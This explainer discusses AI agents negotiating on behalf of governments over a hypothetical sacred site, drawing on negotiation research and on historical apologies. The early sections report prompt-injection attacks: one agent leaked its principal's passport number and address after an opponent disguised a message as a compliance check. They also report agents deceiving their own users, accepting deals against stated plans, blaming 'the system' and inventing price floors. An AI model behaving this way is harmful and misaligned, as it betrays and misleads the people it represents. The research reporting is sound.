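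Agents may be less swayed by the other side when they can hear from their principal. In six of Pan and colleagues' seven games, agents that could consult a simulated user conceded in smaller steps than agents that had only a written description. They also made more offers before the talks ended, 5.0 on average compared with 2.9. This fits the idea that models favour whoever is speaking to them, but the simulated user may simply have given the agents useful information.

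### Persistence and disguised orders

An opponent may also wear an agent down. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites a 2024 study in which Schneider and colleagues found that people could easily exploit models through persistence and adversarial prompts.

Liu compared several tactics by replaying the same situations with a different opponent each time. False deadlines and invented legal limits hardly changed how often agents breached their duties. Very low opening offers combined with slow concessions raised the rate by 6 percentage points. Instructions hidden in the opponent's messages raised it the most, by 16 points. In one case, the opponent disguised a message as an automated compliance check, and Gemma-4-12B replied with its principal's passport number and home address.

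The agents were fairly resistant to ordinary pressure but often obeyed text that looked like an order. North could exploit this by adding a line to its offer that seemed to come from South's foreign ministry. However, Liu's agents had at most ten turns in each negotiation, while a dispute over a shrine could last for months. An agent that refuses a demand ten times might still give in after a thousand.

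### Treating agreement as the goal

Some agents seem to pursue a deal for its own sake. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that told its user it would make a counter-offer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". Another pressed its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would not go lower, although the seller had not said so. In Liang and Xu's study, agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations. Liang and Xu also cite a 2026 study by Kirshner and colleagues, who found AI agents more inclined to agree than people are.

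A general urge to agree cannot explain all the evidence. Andric's agents almost never reached agreement unless they kept a ledger, and the deal rates of Liu's models ranged from 29 to 82 per cent. In Pan and colleagues' games, both users got nothing if the talks failed, so an agent that settled readily may have been following its instructions. South, by contrast, keeps the gate if it walks away.

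Developers can also train models to agree. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model discuss moral dilemmas while playing opposed characters, such as one who wants to cut costs and one who wants the best quality. A second model judged whether they had agreed on a concrete plan. The reward was a score from 0 to 5 if they agreed within seven turns, and 0 otherwise.

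The researchers ran eight attempts at each dilemma and compared each reward *r* with the others:

advantage = (*r* − average reward) ÷ standard deviation.

Suppose four attempts end in a plan that earns 4 and the other four end without agreement and earn 0. The average and standard deviation are both 2, so the successful attempts get an advantage of +1 and the failed ones −1. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of dialogue that led to agreement.

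The score measures an ideal that the researchers call collective agency, which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. It does not depend on whether either character would endorse the plan. The prompt instructs the agents to stay consistent with their character's aims, but a character that rightly refuses to betray those aims earns 0, the same as one that wastes seven turns.

The trained model became much better at resolving conflicts. That skill could help a delegate moderate its principal's demand when a solution suits both sides, but the same training rewards trading the demand away when no such solution exists. Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not give either character something it must never concede, so their experiment does not show how the model would handle a non-negotiable demand.

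### Values that nobody wrote down

A delegate can obey every limit in its brief and still trade away something sacred. Suppose South's ministers forbid any sale of the keys but do not mention the saint's feast day. North proposes moving the main procession to a quieter week, which would reduce the risk of brawls and bring in more money from the car park. The delegate agrees without breaking any instruction, but South's congregation believes the saint appeared on that exact day.

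An agent that signs below a stated limit fails to act on information it has, while one that moves the feast day has no information that the day matters. A simple check can catch the first kind of failure. When Liu added a program that blocked one model from taking binding steps beyond its authority, nearly all of that model's unauthorised agreements disappeared. The program could compare $140 with a limit of $145, but it could have protected the feast day only if someone had listed it.

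Without an instruction, the delegate relies on its own sense of what matters. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral stories that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models put more weight on care and fairness, relative to loyalty, authority and sanctity, than the Americans did. Such a model might easily see the benefit of fewer brawls but miss why the date is holy.

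Larger models from the same developer differed more from the human sample than smaller ones did. A more capable delegate may therefore almost never break a government's stated limits but be more likely to overlook a religious value nobody mentioned. However, the models were judging short stories rather than negotiating, and a large model may also be better at inferring from South's history that the day matters.

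A delegate that would protect the feast day if someone explained its significance could still concede it in a clause about scheduling. The models in Hubbard and colleagues' dilemmas always chose the sacred option over the ordinary one, but those dilemmas described what was at stake.

### Why a price limit is a poor stand-in

Most of the breach rates come from negotiations about money, which differ from disputes over a sacred value. A seller who would accept $145 would also accept $200, so a minimum price is enough to define which offers are acceptable. South's ministers can't express their rule as a minimum sum, because adding money can make a deal unacceptable to them. An agent could therefore never breach a price limit and still treat North's money as an improvement.

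Trading away a sacred value also differs from breaching a price limit in what the principal gets in return. An agent that accepts $140 when its limit is $145 gets nothing for its principal in exchange for the missing $5, whereas North's two billion dollars for the keys would pay for many things that South's government wants. An agent that reliably turns down a low price may be much less reliable at turning down an offer that looks so good for its principal. The breach rates could therefore understate the risk of trading away a sacred value. They could also overstate it, since a model that breaks a price limit through bad arithmetic may still recognise that the keys are not for sale.

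Secrecy also works differently for sacred values than for prices. A seller loses money if its agent reveals the lowest price it would accept, so Liu counts revealing it as a breach of the agent's duties. But a government may want its counterparts to know which of its values are sacred, so that they can avoid making an insulting offer. If South's delegate kept quiet about the feast day to protect its bargaining position, North might propose moving the feast without meaning any harm.

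Asking the principal is also safer when only money is at stake. In Liu's test, an agent that checks with its principal loses only one turn, so a cautious agent can ask about every doubtful offer. But South's ministers might be angry that their delegate had even considered a price for the keys. So the delegate has to recognise some offers as unacceptable without asking, and a test of price limits does not measure whether it can.

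## Can a settlement negotiated by machines carry an apology or an act of recognition?

Money can make these disputes worse, so the shrine delegates may have to settle partly with words instead. North might apologise for the altar or acknowledge South's claim to the shrine. Either delegate could draft such a statement in seconds, but it is less clear whether the statement would calm anyone if one machine offered it and another accepted it.

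### What leaders asked for

In February and March 2007, Atran, Axelrod and the former White House official Richard Davis put possible peace deals to leaders in Israel, Hamas and its rival Fatah. They published their findings that year in *Sacred Barriers to Conflict Resolution*, and Atran and Axelrod later described the interviews at greater length.

Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a peace deal without a right of return. When researchers added substantial American aid for rebuilding, he refused more firmly: "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said an apology was important "but only as a beginning", because something had to be done about the houses and land Palestinians had lost. The researchers asked Binyamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, about two states on the 1967 borders if every major Palestinian faction recognised the Jewish people's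 right to a state. He said "OK", but added that the Palestinians would have to show that they meant it and change their textbooks. He also wanted the border moved so that nobody could hit Israel's main airport with a shoulder-fired missile.

The leaders reacted to money and symbols much as the people in the 2007 surveys had, except that they saw a symbolic concession only as a way to open serious talks. The evidence is a few conversations about hypothetical deals, with politicians who had reasons to look principled. Still, after discussing the symbolic concession, both men immediately turned to houses, land and missile ranges, which delegates can bargain over in the usual way.

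### Keeping the value and changing what it demands

Atran and Axelrod argue that people rarely give up a sacred value but often reinterpret what it requires. Their main historical example is the emperor of Japan. During the Second World War, the United States promised its people and allies that it would accept only "unconditional surrender". Japan's government and people insisted on preserving the emperor, whom many in the American administration and military thought should be executed as a war criminal.

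Some American advisers disagreed, including the anthropologists Ruth Benedict and Margaret Mead. They argued that the Japanese would be less likely to fight to the death if the United States signalled respect for the emperor, and that the occupation could later use his prestige to strengthen moderate politicians. The United States then made clear that he could keep his title and his liberty, but continued to call the surrender unconditional.

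Two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack came in the same few days, so we can't tell from this case how much the gesture achieved. But it does show that a symbolic concession need not be a speech, since this one mostly required the United States to leave the Japanese emperor alone.

A party can also postpone a sacred goal. Sheikh Ahmed Yasin, the founder of Hamas, offered Israel a ten-year truce in return for a Palestinian state in the West Bank and Gaza. At various times he said the truce could be renewed for 30, 40 or 100 years, but he never described it as recognition of Israel. Ami Ayalon, a former head of Israel's internal security agency, thought such a truce could allow dialogue if it banned preparations for an attack and left room for recognition later. Many Israelis saw the offer as a cover for rearming.

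An AI delegate might be good at finding formulas like these, since it can draft hundreds of readings of "the keys" in an afternoon. But a new reading helps only once the people who hold the value adopt it. According to the mediator John Alderdice, the parties in Northern Ireland went back and forth for nine years before they would renounce even plainly outdated claims.

### The case against leaving it to machines

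The worry about AI delegates is that a settlement made wholly by machines can contain money, land and timetables, but not an apology or an act of recognition. The argument is that a symbolic concession works because the adversary sacrifices some of its own values to make it. People can see that sacrifice only if the adversary performs the act itself, and a machine sacrifices nothing when it apologises.

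If this is right, two AI delegates would have only the kinds of offers that tend to backfire when something sacred is at stake. Each step of the argument needs checking, because the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Does the giver have to pay?

*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) uses a standard explanation from economics to show why an apology is more believable when it takes effort or sacrifice. Someone who has done harm has reason to claim to be sorry even if they aren't, so the claim alone proves little. An act is better evidence if only a person who meant the apology would find it worth doing.

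Suppose North's government would lose 8 points of support at home by apologising for the altar. Being forgiven is worth 12 points to a government that wants a lasting peace, but the short truce an apology would bring is worth only 5 to one that plans to seize the shrine next year. Only the sincere government would gain more than it lost by apologising, so South can believe the apology. If North's delegate could instead apologise in a message that the government could later disown, the government would lose only 1 point. Both kinds of government would then send the message, and South would learn nothing from it about North's intentions.

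Szanton et al. (2025) cite experiments on everyday wrongs which found that people judge an apology more sincere when it requires some sacrifice from the wrongdoer. They also cite evidence that a promise to "make it up" to the victim predicts forgiveness better than statements such as "I feel bad".

Sacrifice can't fully explain why such gestures work. In 1971 an American table tennis team went to China and lost match after match. Americans thought of the game as something to play in the basement, but in China it was a matter of national prestige. Atran and Axelrod argue that the gesture gave China a great deal while requiring little of the United States, and they advise negotiators to look for similar opportunities. They write that showing respect for another side's core values is easy, or possible at all, only when it does not compromise one's own. The example is limited, though, because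 the matches opened a relationship between two governments and did not lead anyone to give up a holy place.

The symbolic concessions in the 2007 surveys also calmed people but did not seem to make them trust the deal more, so the concessions may have worked by showing respect rather than by proving good faith.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo write that an apology can also prove understanding. To apologise well, a person has to say what happened, whom it hurt and why it was wrong. A heartfelt apology for the wrong offence fails however much effort went into it. North's government would have to know that the broken altar mattered because, say, southern families had been baptising children at it for centuries. A language model can supply that detail whether or not anyone in North's government knows it, so including it no longer proves much about what the government understands.

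### Does the adversary have to do it in person?

After an earthquake in Kashmir in 2005, the United States sent aid by helicopter and Cuba sent hundreds of doctors. Atran and Axelrod interviewed villagers the following year. Many saw the parachuted supplies and the American agency's signs as an attempt to buy their support without engaging with them personally. They praised the Cubans, who had treated patients in remote villages and left without making speeches. The two countries gave different kinds of help as well as delivering it differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

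In 1995 Japan set up a fund to compensate women whom its forces had held in sexual slavery during World War II. The fund offered the women money and regret, but the government, which owed them an apology, stressed that the money came from citizens and not from the state. South Korea and Taiwan rejected the payments and accused Japan of failing to take clear moral responsibility.

States cannot apologise in person as a friend can. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology* puts it, collective apologies "are done by proxy". For a private wrong, strict accounts hold that only the person who caused the harm has standing to apologise. A representative has standing to apologise for a group if the group sees that person as having the authority to speak for it. The representative need not have done anything wrong, or even feel remorse, and the test of sincerity is what the group does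 afterwards.

West Germany's apology to the Jewish people shows that an apology can start a reconciliation even when its wording is negotiated. In 1951 Israel was desperately short of money, but it would not consider any payment from Germany until Germany publicly expressed contrition. The two sides negotiated a text that Germany could accept and that was sufficient for Israel. The chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, who had opposed the Nazis, delivered the speech to the German parliament on 27 September. He acknowledged the "immeasurable suffering" of the Jews, but he also said that the overwhelming majority of Germans had abominated the crimes and taken no part in them. Atran and Axelrod call the concession half-hearted, since most Germans had at least acquiesced. Israel still accepted it, and reparations followed.

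The man who apologised had not committed the crimes, and he spoke words that negotiators had settled beforehand. Israel had insisted that Germany say them in public.

An apology can fail even when the right person gives it. When Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, apologised in 2004 for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, he blamed a few wayward soldiers and called their conduct "fundamentally un-American". Large parts of the Arab and Muslim world dismissed the apology as insincere.

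*Who Should Apologize when an Employee Transgresses?* (Hill and Boyd, 2015) compared apologies from an employee who had wronged a customer with apologies from the chief executive. An expression of remorse worked better coming from the employee, because consumers felt more empathy for the person at fault. An offer of compensation worked better coming from the chief executive, who could do more to put things right. When the apology only acknowledged that someone had broken a rule, it made no significant difference who gave it.

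If people treat governments similarly, different parts of an apology for the altar might suit different speakers. A northern pilgrim who took part in the brawl could express remorse, and a northern minister could promise repairs. The bare acknowledgement that pilgrims should not break altars might work coming from almost anyone. This is a guess based on a study of customer service in which every speaker was human.

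### Can a machine apologise for a government?

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that a chatbot cannot apologise. They start from the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of the most serious kind of apology, which include accepting blame, having the standing to apologise, committing to reform and feeling appropriate emotions. A bank's recorded apology for a delay has almost none of these features, and they argue that a chatbot's longer apology does no better.

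They also consider whether people could treat a chatbot's words as if they were an apology. This can work for factual statements. A user can take "the museum closes at five" as if someone had asserted it, then check whether it is true. But an apology is something the speaker does, so a user who pretends that the chatbot has apologised only adds to the pretence about the chatbot and learns nothing further about the world.

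They are criticising a chatbot that apologises for its own mistakes, whereas a delegate would be apologising for someone else. If South's delegate conveys an apology from its government, we can check whether the government stands by it. According to *Acting on behalf of another*, an action on someone else's behalf draws its standing from the claims, duties or powers of the person represented. The delegate's lack of remorse then matters no more than an ambassador's indifference would.

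The value of an apology or act of recognition negotiated by machines depends on whether the government bears the political consequences. A treaty clause in which North "acknowledges South's historic claim" binds North once North ratifies it, even if a machine wrote it. Northern politicians can no longer deny the claim without contradicting their own treaty, and northern voters can punish them for acknowledging it. Recognition of this sort should therefore hold up fairly well when machines negotiate it. An apology loses more, because much of its worth comes from people seeing someone with authority deliver it, and everyone knows that a model apologising on behalf of North may also apologise on behalf of North's enemies.

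That distinction between recognition and apology is an inference from how the two acts work. None of the experiments on machine-written apologies involved a government, a treaty or a sacred value.

### When people know that AI wrote the apology

Glikson and Asscher (2023), in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, ran three studies in which people imagined a workplace conflict followed by an apology. When the person apologising had chosen to use AI tools, participants found the apology less authentic and were less willing to forgive. Admitting to using the tools did not help, but using only one of the three available tools did no harm. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give spelling or grammar correction as an example of such light use, and suggest that it does not reduce the apparent effort.

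The effect also appears when an organisation apologises. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) describes an experiment in which a fictitious company apologised for a data breach. People who read that ChatGPT had helped generate the statement found it less sincere and less empathetic, and were less willing to forgive.

In their own experiment, Zhu and Molnar separated what people know from what they might only suspect. They showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex, who was thanking a friend, applying for a job or giving feedback on a project. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and trustworthiness, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score with an average of zero.

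| What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how Alex wrote it | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| It might be Alex's work or AI's | 0.13 |
| AI generated all of it | −0.94 |

The penalty for known AI use was very large. People who weren't reminded that AI might be involved judged the email as if they were certain Alex had written it, even though 46 per cent of them had used AI to write or edit messages in the previous two weeks. According to the University of Michigan, later experiments with more than 1,300 people again found a clear penalty for disclosed AI use. The messages in those experiments included an emailed apology.

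Zhu and Molnar suggest that an uncertain reader averages the two certain impressions, weighted by how likely each seems:

impression = (chance a human wrote it × 0.39) + (chance AI wrote it × −0.94).

The score of 0.13 implies that readers put the chance that AI was involved at about 19 per cent. People would put it much higher in talks they knew machines were conducting. If South's public put it at 80 per cent, the formula gives 0.078 − 0.752, or about −0.67. Alex's readers mostly gave Alex the benefit of the doubt, but a government that announced its use of AI delegates could not count on that.

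Other studies found similar effects, but they differ in ways that matter for a leader who only takes a machine's advice. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found an "AI penalty" both for messages that AI had written entirely and for those it had only helped with, which is less encouraging than Glikson and Asscher's result for light use. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, by Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, found that people saw messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. That fits the economists' account, in which a signal that is easy to send stops being informative. Research summarised in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* found that people were willing to wait days or weeks for a human's reply instead of getting a chatbot's at once, but their good feelings about a human reply faded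 if they thought AI had helped to write it.

Repeated tests have shown that people discount personal messages, including apologies, when they know AI wrote them. Applying this finding to a head of government's apology is an extrapolation. It may not hold, because people expect a friend to write a thank-you note alone but already know that presidents have speechwriters.

### Joint statements drafted by a machine

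People can be much more accepting of a machine's words when no apology is expected. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a 2024 paper by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a question of British public policy. The system drafted statements meant to win the whole group's endorsement, the members ranked and criticised them, and the system revised the leading draft. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

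An argument can still persuade people who are told that an AI wrote it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans. A reader can judge a reason or a compromise on its merits without caring who thought of it.

For the shrine, this suggests that machines could write much of the two governments' joint statements, such as a preamble describing the rock's importance to both peoples. The Habermas Machine's participants had read the statements and decided whether to endorse them, so the final text represented their views. They were also discussing policy, not damage that one participant had done to another's altar. An apology goes from the side that did the harm to the side that suffered it, and endorsement by a third party or by both delegates cannot replace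 the first side's admission.

### A machine proposes and a government performs

Critics of machine settlements overlook that the delegates can negotiate an apology for a person to deliver. They can agree that North's president will apologise for the altar, settle the wording, and make the rest of the deal wait until the president has spoken. The burden of apologising then falls on the president, as it should. The 1951 speech was arranged in the same way, except that people did the negotiating.

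AI delegates could help draft an apology, because a single clause can ruin one. In 2000 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, seemed to apologise to Iran for past offences. But she also said that Iran's military, courts and police remained "in unelected hands". The former Iranian diplomat Mustafa Zahrani told Atran and Axelrod that his country's leaders took this as a call for a coup. If Iran had seen a draft, it could have objected to those words. Atran and Axelrod recommend trying out an apology privately or through back channels, and two AI delegates could go through many drafts without embarrassing anyone.

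Even when delegates negotiate an apology, the government that delivers it has to mean it. Atran and Axelrod advise apologising only for what one sincerely regrets, and a delegate cannot decide what its government regrets. If North's ministers think southern worshippers started the brawl, a delegate that promises contrition has promised regret they don't feel. They may refuse to apologise, or do it so grudgingly that it does more harm than silence. A narrower statement that they believe, such as regret that a northern pilgrim struck the altar, would be worth more.

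A leader who apologizes also has to keep enough support to stay in office. After the failed summit at Camp David in 2000, Israel's prime minister, Ehud Barak, was ready to express regret for the suffering of Palestinian refugees. At talks in Taba in January 2001, Palestinian negotiators softened their demand that Israel accept moral and legal responsibility, once Israel was willing to acknowledge some responsibility and let a limited number of refugees return. Then Barak lost office, and his successor did not want the deal. Atran and Axelrod wonder whether the apology itself reduced Barak's support. The political risk that makes an apology credible can therefore lead to the removal of the only person able to carry it out, so a delegate should find out how North's public would react to an apology before building a treaty around one.

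Money can follow an apology if it looks like repair. Israel accepted German reparations after Germany had acknowledged Nazi crimes. The size of the payment may matter too. In 2005 Atran's team asked the families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. Respondents found 100,000 dinars less acceptable than 10,000, and a million much less acceptable still. A small sum could replace lost wages or a demolished house, but a large one would suggest that the bomber had died for money. By the same reasoning, North might pay only what it costs to mend the altar. A delegate trained to believe that more is better would offer too much.

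Finally, later conduct can undo an apology. China dismissed Japan's repeated apologies for its wartime atrocities when the Japanese prime minister visited a shrine that honours convicted war criminals among the war dead. If northern police let the next group of pilgrims through with hammers, people in South will probably dismiss the apology too, however well it was drafted.

### Does it matter that a machine worked out the gesture?

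Suppose North's president delivers the apology well, and a newspaper then publishes the delegate's notes: "Apology for altar: cost 3, expected gain 25. Recommend." Southerners might feel manipulated. Szanton et al. describe the general difficulty of making amends without seeming to care mainly about one's reputation. The villagers in Kashmir resented American aid because they believed it was calculated.

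People also admire leaders who appear to ignore such calculations. MacLachlan, in *Fiduciary Duties and the Ethics of Public Apology*, praises Michael McCain, the head of a Canadian meat company whose products were contaminated with listeria in 2008. McCain took responsibility before investigators had fully determined the source, and said publicly that he had paid no attention to his lawyers or accountants. A president whose AI delegate had proposed an apology could hardly claim to have ignored the delegate's advice.

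MacLachlan nevertheless defends official apologies against the charge that anyone who apologises in a public role is only acting. Private apologies have mixed motives too, as when a husband is sorry but also wants to sleep in his own bed. On this view, an apology requires the speaker to admit the wrong, take responsibility for it, disavow it and treat the victim as someone who deserved better, and a president can do all of this even after reading a memo on the advantages of apologising.

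The historical cases do not settle the question. The advisers who wanted to spare Japan's emperor had worked out how his survival would serve the United States, and the gesture seems to have helped anyway, but the Japanese public had not seen their memos in 1945. Israel knew that Adenauer's speech had been negotiated because it had helped negotiate the text, but it had asked for the speech and had no reason to be offended that it was prepared. That may be the most promising model for AI delegates, because when the injured side says what it needs to hear and the other side agrees to say it, neither has to pretend that the words were spontaneous.

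An experiment could test this among people who hold something sacred. Everyone would see the same leader give the same apology. Some would be told that human advisers had drafted it, others that an AI had drafted it at the injured side's request, and others that an AI had picked it as the least its side could offer to win a concession. If only the last group rejected the apology, governments could let machines draft such speeches but would need to be careful about what else the machines wrote, such as their reasons for choosing an apology.

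## How could delegation be arranged to protect both the value and the chance of peace?

A government can use AI in a negotiation without letting it sign anything. South could give its delegate full authority, or full authority within red lines. It could instead keep a human negotiator and use the AI as an adviser. Or both governments could confide in a neutral AI that suggests terms to each of them.

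Suppose North offers to share the keys, acknowledge South's claim and pay South a large sum. South's ministers would reject this offer, but they would sign it if the money were removed. Each arrangement might handle the offer differently.

| Arrangement | Likely response to the offer | Error it helps prevent | Error it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | The delegate signs if its brief counts money as a gain | Hardening by angry or over-cautious ministers | Trading away |
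| Delegation with red lines | The delegate refuses if its brief forbids sharing the keys | Trading away anything on the list | Hardening when a better version was within reach |
| AI adviser to a human negotiator | The ministers reject the package and may ask for it without the money | Trading away, if the ministers read offers critically | Hardening if they dismiss good advice, or trading away if they follow bad advice |
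| Neutral AI intermediary | The AI suggests the deal without the money, if South has told it why the money offends | Hardening that happens because each side hides what it would accept | Pressure towards a bad deal if the AI misunderstands a value |

### What people did with an AI's advice

*Choose Your Agent* compares advisers and delegates directly. Its 243 participants played Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game three times, each time with a different kind of help. An adviser suggested a move that the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate moved for the player, who could not veto the move. Gemini 2.5 Flash filled all three roles, and players could choose to play without it on any turn.

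In an earlier study, groups without AI captured about 54 per cent of the possible gains. Access to a delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, while an adviser or a coach made little difference. *Choose Your Agent* attributes the gap to a "human filter". Players changed 29 per cent of the offers their adviser drafted, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. About 70 per cent of players kept their own offer after hearing from the coach, whereas the delegate's offers reached the other players unaltered.

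The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. The delegate's advantage had a P value of 0.033, which rose to 0.10 once the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help. Accepted offers made with AI help produced similar average joint gains in the adviser games (3.20) and the delegate games (3.29). The gap was larger for offers people wrote without AI, which averaged 2.68 in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. The delegates' bold offers may have encouraged other players to improve theirs, or the better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand when the alternative was a delegate. Players with an adviser also had less time to think, because the model took about ten seconds of each one-minute turn.

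### When a lower score is a better deal

The chip game gives every chip a known value for each player, so a computer can calculate the total gain exactly. If a player changes an offer for any reason other than increasing that gain, the change can only look like a loss. South's brief is much less complete. On the civil servants' score sheet, sharing the keys for money is worth 80 points. If a minister struck out the money and asked for an acknowledgement instead, the score would fall to 30, and a researcher using the sheet would record a loss. But by the ministers' judgement, the deal would have improved from 20 to 65.

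The human check that costs people money in a trading game may therefore protect a sacred value. *Choose Your Agent* similarly notes that the even swaps people preferred, such as one chip for one chip, may signal good faith and build trust, but that trust has little time to bring benefits in a game of nine turns.

A human check can also harden a demand. A minister still furious about the altar might strike out a sentence of sympathy for North's pilgrims that the cabinet would accept a week later. Putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee a check either, since the analysts in Anthropic's experiment mostly adopted whichever method their AI agent favoured.

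South could let its delegate settle the car park and the repair schedule, and have people decide about the keys and the wording of any statement. Splitting up a negotiation this way usually rules out deals that trade a concession on one issue for a concession on another. South would lose less than most, because it has already ruled out the most obvious trade, money for the keys. But an ordinary clause can still affect something sacred, as when a new timetable moves the saint's feast day, so someone who knows the congregation should read the whole text.

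### An intermediary that both sides can confide in

Russell Yang and Julian Nyarko tested a neutral AI in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. An information fiduciary is someone who receives confidential information and must not use it against the person who gave it. The researchers recruited 344 people to negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain from a geography teacher to a small business owner. In one group, after a pair reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately about its interests. It then drafted a new agreement, which replaced the first only if both sides accepted it.

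Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. Participants' average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 out of 7 with the intermediary and 4.90 without it. The AI did not change the price in 73 of the 75 pairs. It mostly added terms that people had not thought to include, such as closing dates, payment arrangements and who would handle the transfer.

The timing of the interviews may explain why people were willing to talk. A buyer who urgently needs the domain will hide the deadline while the price is still being negotiated, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can safely reveal the deadline, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

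Yang and Nyarko caution that some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of an interview or from hearing that the new offer was good for both sides. They also did not score the agreements, so the high acceptance rate does not prove the new terms were worth more.

These confidences were safe partly because the main issue had already been settled, but in the shrine dispute it is still open. If North learned that South would share the keys in return for an acknowledgement, it could take shared control as its starting point and demand more. The governments could reduce this risk by treating the present arrangement as the first agreement, which would stand unless both sides accepted the AI's proposal.

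The AI should then announce only whether both governments had said yes. A government could learn the other's answer only by saying yes itself, because if it said no, the announcement would be the same whatever the other had said. The proposal's wording might still reveal what the other side had confided, and both governments would have to trust whoever ran the model.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, studied 164 disputes in which a person played an online seller arguing with a buyer, played by GPT-4o, over a basketball jersey. The two had to agree on a refund, what to do about two hostile reviews, and who would apologise. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had no mediator.

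The sellers' messages became less negative after the AI mediator stepped in, but not significantly so after the human one did. The talks failed in 47 per cent of disputes with the AI, 58 per cent with a human mediator and 54 per cent with none, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

The AI suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. In one message, it suggested that the buyer apologise and the seller take down a review and give 20 per cent store credit. Such suggestions are useful when everything in dispute is an ordinary good. Sellers apparently didn't treat the apology as sacred, since they gave it only about 15 of the 100 points they divided among the issues. But an intermediary at the shrine that combined an apology for the altar with a share of the car-park income might insult both governments. A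 neutral AI therefore needs to know which exchanges are forbidden, just as a delegate does.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a more cautious design, in which the AI prepares a summary for a human mediator to review before the parties meet. It warns that such summaries may misrepresent a party's interests. Each government could correct the summary of its own position before the mediator relies on it.

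### Looking at forbidden trades in private

AI delegates might also help by considering taboo trade-offs that a leader cannot be seen to consider, such as putting a price on something sacred. Two delegates could go through thousands of possible deals in private, including offensive ones, and show the governments only the few that both governments might sign.

Diplomats already use back channels, secret talks authorised by leaders, for a similar purpose. Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, argues that they let leaders discuss ideas that would be "nonstarters" in public. Official talks between Israel and the Palestinians began in 1991 and produced no agreement for two years. In early 1993, Israeli and Palestine Liberation Organization negotiators began meeting secretly near Oslo. By August they had finished a declaration of principles and letters in which each side recognised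 the other.

Recognition was a symbolic concession, so Oslo is better evidence for private talks about words and status than for private talks about price. If South would refuse every sum for the keys, having a delegate find out how much North would pay gains nothing and leaves a record that could disgrace the government. South could let its delegate explore apologies, titles and ceremonies freely but forbid it to put a price on the keys, even in a private draft. The delegate could still discuss money for repairing the altar.

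No experiment seems to have tested whether people blame a leader for the options a machine evaluated. They might see the evaluation as a harmless calculation, or they might reason that somebody told the machine to do it.

### A public that has to ratify the deal

The privacy ends when the governments need approval at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other at one level and with their own parties, officials and interest groups at the other. Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home that a deal needs, whether or not there is a formal vote. South's treaty might need both a majority in parliament and the cooperation of the priests who run the shrine.

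Putnam defines a side's win-set as the set of agreements that would win approval at home. A deal can succeed only if it lies in both sides' win-sets. Those who ratify it must accept or reject it as a whole, because any change reopens the talks with the other side. Before the Falklands War, negotiators reached several tentative agreements that London or Buenos Aires then rejected for domestic reasons.

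Private exploration can therefore produce deals that both governments like but neither can deliver. Putnam's example is the American plan to exchange arms for hostages with Iran. Both governments seem to have favoured it, but the talks collapsed as soon as they became public. A delegate that knew only what South's ministers would accept could likewise settle on a deal about the keys that the ministers couldn't deliver.

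The secrecy may also reduce public support. In a German survey experiment, *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors* found that people were almost 16 per cent less likely to approve of an otherwise identical agreement if the negotiations had not been transparent. If that is a proportion of the original support, support for a treaty would fall from 55 per cent to about 46 per cent, enough to lose a referendum. The experiment covered trade and environmental agreements, so the effect on an agreement about a shrine could be larger or smaller.

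The years after Oslo show the danger. Israel and the Palestinians kept returning to secret channels, and opposition grew on both sides. The Israeli negotiator Uri Savir later said of this method that "you cannot prepare public opinion in the same way as in open diplomacy". In November 1995 an Israeli opponent of the peace process killed Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin, and the government elected the next year suspended and renegotiated troop withdrawals Israel had already agreed to.

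Wanis-St. John concludes that back channels help to produce early breakthroughs, but that constant use of them makes agreements harder to carry out. Evidence from a single conflict cannot prove this, since leaders may have chosen secrecy because opposition was already strong. Wanis-St. John advises using less secrecy as talks go on and putting more public effort into winning support. Pruitt (2008) similarly warns that heavy reliance on back channels can produce flimsy agreements, and recommends taking enough time to assemble a broad central coalition.

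AI delegates make that time easier to skip because they could finish a treaty in an afternoon, before South's bishops or opposition parties knew about the talks. South could instead publish the rules of the talks at the start, including what the delegates may discuss and who must approve the result, while keeping individual offers private. If a newspaper later obtained the transcript, readers would see that the delegates had followed the published rules.

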